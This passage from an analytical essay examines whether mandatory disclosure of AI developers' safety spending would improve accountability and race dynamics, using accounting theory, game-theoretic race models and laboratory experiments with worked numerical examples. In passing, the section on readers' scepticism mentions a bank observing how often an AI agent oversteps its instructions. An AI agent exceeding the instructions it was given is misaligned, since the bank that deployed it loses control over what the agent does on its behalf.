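So far, readers have seen spending exactly. Suppose instead that developers spend $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $30 million, and that published figures contain errors with the same standard deviation. When a developer publishes a figure of $160 million, readers should suspect that part of the excess is error. If both spending and errors follow a normal distribution, the weight they should put on the excess is

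w = variance of spending / (variance of spending + variance of error)

which is 900/(900 + 900), or 0.5. They should therefore estimate that the developer spent $130 million.

A report can explain the figure. Suppose the developer publishes a breakdown, checked by an accountant, that confirms the $160 million and reduces the standard deviation of the error to $10 million. The weight rises to 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9, and readers should now estimate $154 million. Without the breakdown, readers would have counted only half of the developer's extra spending.

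A developer can also use a report to exploit the error. Suppose another developer also discloses $160 million, but it spent only $120 million on safety and counted ordinary security work as the rest. Instead of a breakdown, it could publish a long account of its safety research without saying which projects the $160 million paid for, and hope readers assume the research accounts for all of it.

If developers can easily break down their spending and outsiders can check the breakdowns, readers can treat a missing one as bad news, because developers with favourable breakdowns would publish them (the unravelling argument). If nobody can check the breakdowns, every developer will say that its spending figure understates its efforts, and readers should ignore these claims. An error-prone figure therefore makes a good report more valuable, but it also lets developers gain more from a misleading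 one.

### Why an exact figure can distort spending

A mandate may do better to leave the figure somewhat imprecise than to make it as exact as possible. In *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*, Kanodia, Singh and Spero (2005) study a firm whose managers know more than outsiders about how profitable an investment will be. They find that some imprecision in measuring the investment could make the firm more valuable.

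A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer would spend θ on safety if nobody were watching, and θ is higher for developers with more effective programmes. Its own benefit from spending k, after costs, is θk − k²/2, which is highest at k = θ. Each unit of spending also benefits customers by g, and they pay for the spending that they believe took place. They pay a further R for each unit of effectiveness that they infer from the figure. If they put weight w on unexpected changes in the figure, the developer keeps spending until

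θ − k + w(g + R) = 0, so k = θ + w(g + R)

The best level, counting the customers' benefit, is θ + g. It doesn't depend on R, because a programme doesn't become more effective when customers think better of it.

Let θ be $100 million, g $20 million and R $30 million, so that the best level is $120 million:

| How customers see spending | Weight w | What the developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | $100 million |
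| With a moderate error | 0.4 | $120 million |
| Exactly | 1 | $150 million |

The developer spends too little if customers can't see its spending, because it ignores their benefit, and too much if they see it exactly, because it wants to look effective. The best weight is g/(g + R), or 0.4, which requires the variance of the error to be 1.5 times the variance of θ. The best figure is therefore less precise when developers differ more in hidden effectiveness. Kanodia and colleagues likewise identify this gap in knowledge as a key factor in how much imprecision is best.

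But this is a weak argument for keeping safety figures vague. Suppose the developer's safety work also protects people who pay it nothing, and counting their benefit makes $160 million the best level. The exact figure then gives the best result in the table. I think frontier AI is closer to this case, because an accident could hurt many people who never bought anything from the developer.

Other accounting theory also counts against deliberate vagueness. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement* examines a firm whose managers may or may not have information and can hide it if they do. The paper shows that when this uncertainty is the only friction, imprecision can reduce withholding but always lowers the firm's value. Imprecision can be worthwhile only when there are further complications.

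Kanodia and Haresh Sapra, whose work Chicago Booth describes, note that investors' inferences from earnings tend to improve a firm's investment, while their inferences from net cash flow tend to make it worse. Earnings generally separate long-term investment from running costs, but net cash flow combines them. By analogy, a safety figure that separates a new testing facility from ordinary running costs might lead to better decisions than a single total for everything a developer paid out.

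### Whether developers would still choose to publish

A safety report can help readers only if the developer keeps publishing it. *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn, 2005) shows that what firms must disclose is crucial to what else they choose to disclose. Two models from the previous section suggest that mandatory spending disclosure could make developers either more or less likely to publish safety reports, depending on why they stay silent.

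In Verrecchia's model, publishing is costly. When quality was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and publishing cost 0.1, developers with quality above 0.2 published, which was 80% of them. If readers can also tell from a mandatory spending figure whether a developer's quality is in the lower or upper half, the same calculation applies within each half, and the threshold is 0.2 above the bottom of each. Developers between 0.2 and 0.5 and between 0.7 and 1 then publish, so the share that publishes falls from 80% to 60%.

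Developers with quality between 0.5 and 0.7 published before the mandate but no longer do. Readers now rate silent developers in the upper half at 0.6, so even a developer at 0.69 would gain only 0.09 by publishing, less than the 0.1 it would have to give up. If spending data told readers a developer's quality to within a range of 0.2 or less, no developer would gain by publishing. In this model, the mandate leads some developers to stop publishing reports, and it can do so even when those reports would still contain information that readers want.

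Dye's model leads to the opposite prediction. In the model, a developer can hide bad results because readers think it may have no results at all. If the law required developers to publish what they spend on testing, readers would doubt that a developer with a large testing budget had no results. Raising the probability that a developer has results from 0.75 to 0.99 cuts the share of silent developers from 50% to 10%.

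The better prediction depends on the type of information. A developer may withhold details of how its safeguards fail because they would help attackers, and disclosing its budget would not reduce that risk. If a developer withholds test results that are safe to publish, it is more likely relying on outsiders to think it may never have run the test, which would be harder to believe if they could see a budget for testing. A mandate could therefore lead the same developer to publish more test results and fewer details of its safeguards.

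Einhorn illustrates her model with the choice between aggregated and disaggregated disclosures, which would also matter for safety budgets. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on security and $50 million on testing its models. With no mandate, it might announce the $150 million. If the law makes it publish the $200 million total, the same announcement also reveals that only $50 million goes to testing, so the developer may prefer not to disclose the split. A developer that spends $50 million on security and $150 million on testing has a new reason to disclose its split.

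Legal exemptions also affect what developers volunteer. *Disclosure Substitution* models managers who can redact parts of a detailed mandatory disclosure and also volunteer an aggregate figure, such as an earnings forecast. Managers who redact are more likely to volunteer the aggregate. If a law let AI developers redact their spending on individual projects as trade secrets, more developers might announce impressive totals. These announcements would partly replace the details the law was meant to reveal.

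Stricter enforcement may not solve this. Franke and Simons (2023) warn in *Enforcement and disclosure* that enforcement could have unintended effects on firms' incentives to disclose voluntarily. For example, if a regulator punishes errors in the mandatory figure, a cautious developer's lawyers might worry about publishing any extra number that could be compared with it.

### The confirmation effect

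Mandatory numbers can also make voluntary statements more believable, because outsiders can compare the two. Gigler and Hemmer (1998) examined this confirmatory role of mandatory financial reports. An audited report may contain little news because managers have already told investors most of what is in it, but managers who know the report is coming have reason to be truthful earlier. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, call this the confirmation hypothesis and report evidence for it from managers' forecasts.

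Suppose a developer says in a safety report that 200 people spent six months looking for dangerous behaviour in its new model. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the work would cost $50 million. An audited testing budget of $12 million would show that the claim is false. Suppose also that the claim would win the developer the $20 million contract from the earlier example. If publishing the budget raises the chance of detection from 5% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter the lie falls from $400 million to $25 million.

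The effect depends on how detailed the mandatory figure is. If the developer had to publish only its total safety spending, $900 million, outsiders couldn't tell whether $50 million of it had gone on that search. They could still easily check claims about the whole programme, such as "we doubled our safety spending this year".

A spending figure can't confirm everything in a safety report, even with a full breakdown. A test costs about the same whether the model passes or fails. In the worked example, developers whose models failed could still claim a pass, and their budgets would look the same as everyone else's. Someone would have to audit the results to confirm the claim. If audits deterred all but half of the developers with failed tests from claiming a pass, an otherwise unverified claim would raise the reader's estimate from 0.7 to 0.79. If only a tenth still claimed a pass, the estimate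 would rise to 0.88, close to the 0.91 for a verified pass.

Disclosed spending can still help indirectly by confirming how hard the developer searched. But readers need other reasons to trust what the developer says it found, such as an outside review or the risk that an employee would expose a false report.

An annual spending figure may also come too late to help a customer. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, so the annual figure would come out after two to four of them. By then, a customer may have bought the model, used it and replaced it with a newer one. A quarterly figure would let outsiders catch false claims sooner, but Gigler and Hemmer argue that more frequent reporting makes it harder to motivate managers whose effort the owners can't see.

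The right reaction to a published spending figure may not be proportional to the surprise. Cianciaruso and Sridhar (2018), in *Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, model firms that sometimes have hard information about past performance and soft information about their prospects. When these firms plan their disclosures over several periods, share prices react nonlinearly to both voluntary and mandatory disclosures. A safety budget twice as far above expectations might therefore deserve more or less than twice the reaction, depending on what the developer had already chosen to disclose.

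### Effort moves to what readers can see

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain why a published spending figure can also make safety work worse. They consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer increases the rewards for the measured tasks, the worker spends less time on the others. When an important task is hard to measure, weak rewards for all tasks can be better than strong rewards for the measured ones.

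Suppose the head of a safety team has 100 weeks of senior staff time to divide between expanding the programme, which raises the spending figure, and looking closely at the model, which doesn't. Let b be the weeks that go on expansion and a the weeks on close examination. If the developer values the two tasks equally and each has diminishing returns, it will want to maximise

10√a + 10√b

and will choose 50 weeks of each. Now spending becomes public, and readers' approval doubles the value of expansion, so the second term becomes 20√b. The best choice is now b = 4a, which gives 80 weeks of expansion and only 20 of close examination. The spending figure has gone up, while the work most likely to find a subtle flaw has fallen by more than half.

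A verified report on results could correct this. If readers also rewarded the findings of close examination, doubling its value too, the developer would go back to spending 50 weeks on each. In this example, disclosing spending strengthens the case for reports, because a figure for inputs alone shifts the developer's effort toward one kind of work. A report without credible information about results wouldn't help, because readers would have no reason to reward it.

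The example holds total effort fixed. If disclosing its spending led the developer to give its safety team 300 weeks, the same 4:1 split would leave 60 weeks for close examination, more than before the mandate. A mandate could therefore improve safety even while distorting how effort is divided, if it makes developers do much more safety work in total.

Disclosing spending can also discourage developers from making safety work cheaper. A developer that uses AI to automate $50 million of testing for $10 million becomes more efficient, but its safety spending falls by $40 million. To avoid reporting that drop, it may keep the old system or relabel some other activity as safety. A report describing the new system and its results would let the developer save the money without looking careless.

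Einhorn and Ziv (2007) describe information about a firm as unbalanced when it covers some of the firm's operations and disregards others, and credit Holmström and Milgrom with identifying this as a cause of inefficient production. They add that managers who foresee the distortion become less inclined to acquire information and disclose it voluntarily. For instance, a developer might choose not to measure how many flaws its team finds if it expects readers to reward a high count regardless of how serious the flaws are. The developer would be reasonably worried about bad incentives, but outsiders could easily mistake the missing measure for a lack of interest in safety.

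### How models of AI development treat visible safety

Some recent economic models deal with AI safety directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), a provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies. In one example, these are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice. Tsoy focuses on such lower-impact errors rather than catastrophic risks.

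The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, which Tsoy measures by the number n of data points. It then bargains with each company over an access fee. Each company can add k data points of its own, which are more relevant to its business, before it competes for customers. The effective amount of safety training is

k + (n + 1)^ρ

where ρ measures how useful the provider's data is to the company. If ρ were 0.5, for example, 9,999 of the provider's data points would be worth 100 of the company's own.

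The companies see n before they negotiate, and a given n produces the same improvement whichever provider paid for it. A safety report would therefore be redundant in this model, as it was for the official who needed only an audited total. In the main version of the model, the provider isn't liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so it earns a return on safety only because companies will pay more for a safer AI model. If they couldn't see n, the fee wouldn't depend on it and the provider would have no reason to invest. Even when n is visible, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Publishing safety spending could therefore support the market's incentives but still leave them too weak.

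*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also describes a general developer that moves first and a specialist that then adapts the developer's model to a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. The paper's main finding is that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

A small example uses the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, except that the two companies split revenue equally instead of bargaining over the split. Revenue is 4 for each unit of final safety. Bringing the model to safety level x costs the developer x², and raising it by a further y costs the specialist y². Without regulation, the developer brings the model to level 1 and the specialist raises it to 2. Each receives 4, pays 1 and keeps 3.

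Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 1.8. If the developer does nothing, the specialist must pay 1.8², or 3.24, to meet the minimum. It still receives 3.6, so it goes ahead. The developer also receives 3.6 and pays nothing, which is better than the 3 it had before, so it chooses to do nothing. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues show that suitable minimums for both companies can avoid this problem and even leave both better off than with no regulation.

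In their model, the specialist sees how safe the general model is before doing any work, and the regulator can enforce a minimum level of safety. Both know more than they would from seeing only the developer's spending. Suppose instead that the specialist knows only that the developer spent 1 on safety. An efficient developer reaches safety level 1 with that money, but one whose costs are four times as high reaches only 0.5. A specialist that must reach level 2.5 would then have to spend 1.5² = 2.25 if it starts from the first developer's model and 2² = 4 if it starts from the second's. It would therefore want to see verified test results before choosing a developer, even if it knew what each had spent.

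Neither model includes a developer that decides whether to write a report about its safety work. The arguments above about reports come from accounting theory and depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Accounting models usually have investors who agree on what they value and express it in a share price. But a bank, a regulator and an employee want different things from an AI developer, and a shareholder may prefer a smaller safety budget. Accounting models also rely on performance measures that managers can't freely rewrite, but the safety of an AI model has no equivalent of audited earnings.

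Outsiders can also check claims about profits sooner than claims about safety. A firm that exaggerates its prospects will usually disappoint investors within a few years. Suppose a careless AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 that a developer is careful, and then sees a year without a catastrophe, should raise her estimate only to 0.999/(0.999 + 0.99), or about 0.502. She would have to rely mostly on test results and records of smaller incidents for the kind of confirmation that investors get from profits.

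## Theory: how rivals respond to visible safety spending

Rival developers would also read published spending figures, and could use them to decide how fast to work and how much care to take. Those decisions affect everyone an accident could hurt, so a disclosure mandate could make AI development safer or more dangerous even if customers and regulators never looked at the figures.

### Knowing how capable the others are

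One well-known model of this kind suggests that secrecy can be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, information increases it too.

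To see why, suppose there are two teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. The team whose capability minus precaution is higher finishes first, and each team cares only about finishing first with a safe AI.

If nobody knows any team's capability, both teams choose the same level of precaution, s, and each wins half the time. Raising s by a small amount d makes a winning team's AI safer, which adds d/2 to the team's expected payoff, but it also lowers the team's chance of winning by d, which subtracts s × d. The two effects cancel out when s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%.

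Now suppose both capabilities are public, and one team leads by 0.1. If the leader took more precaution than 0.1, the other team could overtake it by taking less. The leader therefore chooses 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90%. The average lead between two such teams is 1/3, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67%.

Information doesn't always hurt in this example. A team that knows it leads by 0.8 can take a precaution of 0.8 without falling behind, which is more than it would take if it didn't know its lead. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead follows the same logic. The danger comes from close races, and several frontier developers now release models of similar strength.

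Figures on safety spending may also reveal a developer's capability. If a developer reports that it used 10 units of compute on safety, and that this was 5% of its total, rivals can work out that it has 200 units. Publishing only the percentage would hide the total, but a sudden fall in it could still suggest to rivals that the developer had moved compute to a large training run.

### When rivals see the split between speed and safety

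*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size, so a large total budget is not reassuring by itself.

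If rivals know a firm's total resources, they can work out what it spends on speed from its safety budget. For example, a firm with 100 units that puts 30 into safety has 70 left for speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. A published safety budget might be such a device if rivals see it before they choose their own.

The two-team example can show how much the order of moves might matter. Keep both capabilities secret, but suppose the first team has to publish its precaution before the second chooses. If the first team chooses 1, the second wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so it maximises

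s × (1 − s²/2), which gives s = √(2/3), or 0.82

The second team takes more precaution than before because it faces a slower rival. The first team now wins only a third of the time, but its AI is always safe, so publishing raises its chance of finishing first with a safe AI from 1/4 to 1/3. The probability of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

This result depends on capability staying secret. If rivals also knew that the first team led by 0.1, that team would again have to limit its precaution to 0.1. In this example, the safest arrangement is for precautions to be visible and capabilities hidden. Developers who announce benchmark scores and keep their safety budgets private do roughly the opposite.

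Rivals may respond much less helpfully than the second team does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each put half of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. He takes the starting 75% probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so his numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the shared level that would be best for the three labs as a group, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6%.

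Rivals might even speed up in response to a smaller cut. When one lab slows, each rival's chance of winning the commercial prize rises. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but if its chance has moved closer to one half, it can also improve that chance more by working faster. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if

prize / value each lab keeps whether or not it wins > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs. With three labs the prize must be more than 3 times the other value, and with four labs more than 8 times. A developer that publishes a cautious budget in a crowded industry is therefore taking a bigger gamble on its rivals' response.

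Gan also raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, which is similar to imposing a minimum safety share. The labs respond by putting 75% of their compute into research, and the risk falls only to 54%. That response would leave no compute for customers. Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' objective, so he probably overstates how much real developers would speed up. But extra safety spending could still make some developers feel safe enough to go faster.

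Gan distinguishes monitoring safety compute from publishing capability findings. If all labs published their findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is but can't use its work, so the two results don't contradict each other. Disclosing safety budgets wouldn't let labs use each other's work either.

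### Small errors and the value of commitment

The first team in the example gained because the second could see exactly how much precaution it had taken. Real spending figures contain errors, and Bagwell (1995) showed that even a tiny error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose developer A can spend heavily or lightly on safety. Heavy spending costs A 1, but A gains 3 if developer B spends heavily. B wants to match A. If B can see exactly how much A spends, then A spends heavily, B does the same, and A gains a net 2.

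Now suppose the published figure is wrong 1% of the time. If B were certain that A spends heavily, it would treat a low figure as an error and spend heavily anyway. A could then save 1 by spending lightly without changing what B does, so B can't be certain that A spends heavily. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to spend lightly, as if A had published nothing.

The argument is logically sound but fragile, because the same game has another equilibrium. In it, A spends heavily 99% of the time, and 66% of the time that B sees a low figure, it still acts as if A had spent heavily. A's expected gain is then 1.99, almost as much as with an exact figure.

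Maggi (1999) found a more realistic reason why commitment can survive. If A has private information about its own costs or priorities, B doesn't know in advance what A will spend and has to take the figure seriously. Suppose A would spend $100 million if B couldn't see it and $120 million if B saw it exactly, because B would match part of the increase. With an imperfect figure, A spends

$100 million + w × $20 million

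where w is the weight that B puts on an unexpected change in the figure, as in the earlier examples with errors. If B already knows everything about A's costs and priorities, w is 0 and A spends $100 million. If B's uncertainty about A has the same variance as the error, w is 0.5 and A spends $110 million. Cutting the variance of the error to a ninth of that raises A's spending to $118 million.

Frontier developers seem to face conditions closer to those in Maggi's model than in Bagwell's. Rivals know little about one another's safety programmes and can't be sure of one another's intentions. Patell and Guest make a similar assumption in their models of how a state could signal restraint, where only the state itself knows how restrained it is.

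Safety reports could strengthen or weaken the commitment. A checked breakdown of spending strengthens it by reducing the error. But if a report explained a developer's priorities well enough for rivals to predict its spending, they would have less reason to react to the actual figure.

### How long a developer can race unnoticed

Even an accurate spending figure may arrive too late. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms are "pacing" when both advance at the same rate as the threshold.

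Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, so a firm that secretly switches to full speed can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and the lag is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't undo the lead.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions are then:

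- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag, because the firms would rather race together than pace together.
- If λ is at least that high but below (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some limit L*. The threat of a race keeps both firms in line.
- If λ ≥ (1 − g)α, pacing can last with any lag, because a firm would rather stay safe than take the lead.

To see what this could mean for reporting dates, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 33% (α = 0.5 and β = 0.4). Let g be 0.5 and the discount rate 20% a year. Setting the payoff from secretly racing equal to the payoff from pacing gives these limits:

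| Yearly disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 8% | 12 months |
| 15% | 44 months |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

The limit is very sensitive to the risk, and nobody knows the true risk to within a few percentage points. A short lag also doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Two firms that expect each other to race will both race, even if each can see the other perfectly.

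Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the firms, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. Published safety spending is a poorer guide to whether a developer is racing, because it would look normal if the developer raced in secret without changing its safety team.

Spending has no effect on safety in this model either, since the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. If a mandate led developers to spend more and that made the threshold rise faster, pacing would become easier. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the minimum disaster rate for pacing from 5% to 3%.

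### Why more transparency can make things worse before it makes them better

The previous model assumes that both firms are rational. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Stopping is permanent, and the rival learns of it after a random delay. A rational firm wants to stop if its rival stops too, because the disaster risk ends once both have stopped.

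Both firms can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears. Faster news helps the firm that stops first, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also tempts each firm to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm loses little by carrying on for the short time it takes to confirm that its rival has stopped.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. If their unit of time is a year, disaster strikes at a rate of one a year while either firm is racing. A firm that stops when its rival never will loses 0.44 years' worth of current profit compared with racing on. The table shows the possible gains from stopping if the rival is rational, multiplied by the odds. Each way of stopping makes sense only where this weighted gain exceeds 0.44.

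| Average delay of news | Stopping together instead of waiting to check | Stopping first instead of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 3 months | 0.10 | 0.58 |

With a three-year delay, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. With a one-year delay, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and both firms race until disaster strikes. With a three-month delay, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival would otherwise hold out, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 56%. A regulator that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore make things worse, and would have to shorten it much further to improve them.

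This problem mostly disappears when firms trust each other. If each were certain the other was rational, racing forever would be an equilibrium in this example only if news took more than 15 years on average to arrive. An 8% chance is very pessimistic, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is likely.

Developers could be similarly tempted to delay safety spending until they see what a rival spends. Suppose two developers agree to double their safety spending next year. If each will soon see the other's audited figure, either might wait for it before spending more. An agreement to start both increases on the same date, with a penalty for missing it, would discourage waiting more than a promise to follow the other's lead.

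### Warnings that look self-serving

Developers may also share evidence of danger, but rivals have good reason to be suspicious of it, because a warning that persuades everyone else to slow down could help the lab that issued it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines two labs that each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both labs fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so they may fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling.

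Selective disclosure makes this worse, just as hidden test runs weaken a published pass. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if a danger is imminent and 20% of the time if it isn't. One alarming result should raise a rival's estimate that the danger is imminent from 0.3 to 0.63, but only to 0.42 if the rival assumes that the lab ran four independent tests and published the most alarming result. A rival that acts only when its estimate exceeds 0.5 would then ignore the warning, even if the lab had run only one test.

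According to the ICML model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. This is more likely when the warning is about a flaw in a widely used training method than when it is about a danger found only in the most advanced model. The lab that built that model may therefore have the best evidence of the danger but be the least able to convince its rivals.

Visible spending could help rivals judge whether a lab's warning is sincere. A lab that believes its own warning should be willing to pay for the safety project, so a large increase in its audited safety spending would support the warning, while a flat budget would make it look like a tactic. Rivals could also use a testing budget to judge whether the lab had run one test or many. If the figures were annual, rivals would have to wait months to make either judgment.

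A believable warning still might not slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited disaster would do little to affect the race unless it changed what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. Such a disaster could speed up the race if developers thought their own prospects were better than their rivals'.

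### Quarterly or annual, public or confidential

If developers had to publish annual figures within three months of the end of the year, a cut to a safety programme in January could go unnoticed for 15 months. With quarterly figures due within a month, the longest delay would be four months. In the pacing example with an 8% disaster rate, quarterly figures would arrive soon enough and annual ones too late, provided that the figures could reveal secret racing at all. Quarterly figures would also be better in the stopping example, where a delay of about a year was the worst of the three delays.

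A single large purchase can distort quarterly figures. If rivals rely less on noisier figures, a developer gains less by committing to a high safety budget. A regulator could require a quarterly safety share averaged over the past year, but averaging would hide a sudden cut for longer.

Choosing who sees the figures involves a similar conflict. If only a regulator sees them, rivals can't use them to work out how much compute a developer has. But rivals also can't respond to the developer's caution, so the developer loses the benefit that the first team gained by publishing its precautions. Regulators could still use the information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI races, suggests that mandatory transparency could be critical "even if just for government officials". Players in those games often stole model weights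 or algorithmic secrets, which is another reason to limit how much technical detail a mandate makes public.

A regulator could also receive detailed figures and publish only whether each developer had kept to an announced safety share. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm needs to know whether its rival has broken the arrangement, but not how capable the rival's models are. A prompt yes-or-no announcement could reveal a breach without revealing those capabilities. Rivals would have to trust the regulator's definition of safety spending, and a developer could pass the check by relabelling other work as safety.

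Most of these models concern speed or capability, so they apply to safety budgets only indirectly. Safety spending is only weakly linked to speed or capability while compute is growing fast. Suppose a developer doubles its compute from 200 units to 400 and raises its safety share from 5% to 10%. Its safety compute rises from 10 units to 40, which looks like a large shift toward caution. But if half of its compute still goes to capability research, its capability compute has doubled from 100 units to 200, and a rival that watches only the safety share would miss the increase.

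## Experiments, and disclosure rules in other industries

In the models so far, readers and rivals work out what a published figure, or a missing one, implies. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people do this. Evidence on how companies respond to disclosure rules comes mostly from other industries, including mining and health insurance, and only some of it applies to AI.

### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

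Unravelling works only if readers are suspicious of whatever a developer leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game. One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a second player, the receiver, or stays silent. The sender can't lie. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

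Senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected the other side to do. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Senders seem to have understood the game well, and they took advantage of receivers, many of whom weren't sceptical enough when senders stayed silent.

Suppose receivers guess 2.2 on average when a sender discloses nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent. If those two numbers are equally common, the silent senders average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by 0.7. Unravelling can't go further until receivers learn to guess below 2.

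Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. A bank that uses an AI agent gets such feedback, because it can see how often the agent oversteps its instructions. Someone interpreting a developer's silence about catastrophic risk gets almost none, and might learn that they were too trusting only after a catastrophe.

Every receiver in the game knows that the sender has a number, which isn't always true in the real problem. The game therefore leaves out a possibility in Dye's model, that a sender is silent because it has nothing to disclose. Professional reviewers are probably also more suspicious than the average laboratory player. But if ordinary customers and legislators resemble the receivers, silence would hurt a careless developer less than unravelling theory predicts, and those readers would learn more from a mandate than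 the theory suggests.

### How competitors react to each other's caution

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it alone got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6, while two Unsafe players got 2 each and two Safe players got 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half of that each.

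Only winners, including players who tied, risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After every round, each player saw the other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

Some arithmetic shows how tempting Unsafe was. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 9 + 50 = 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so the expected payoff is

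0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4

A player can score very well by being a little reckless, as long as the other player doesn't do the same. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 0.1 × 68 = 6.8 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages and test statistics agree with each other.) Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved.

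The findings about rivals come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. In the simplest one, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen it in the previous round, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 70%. The estimate depends a good deal on the method, though. In the model that the researchers had planned, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to be reckless, the corresponding odds for a player who had just chosen Safe were only 1.3 times as high, and chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

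The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is barely significant, and it is not significant when the analysis excludes players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those in the lead were more likely to choose it again.

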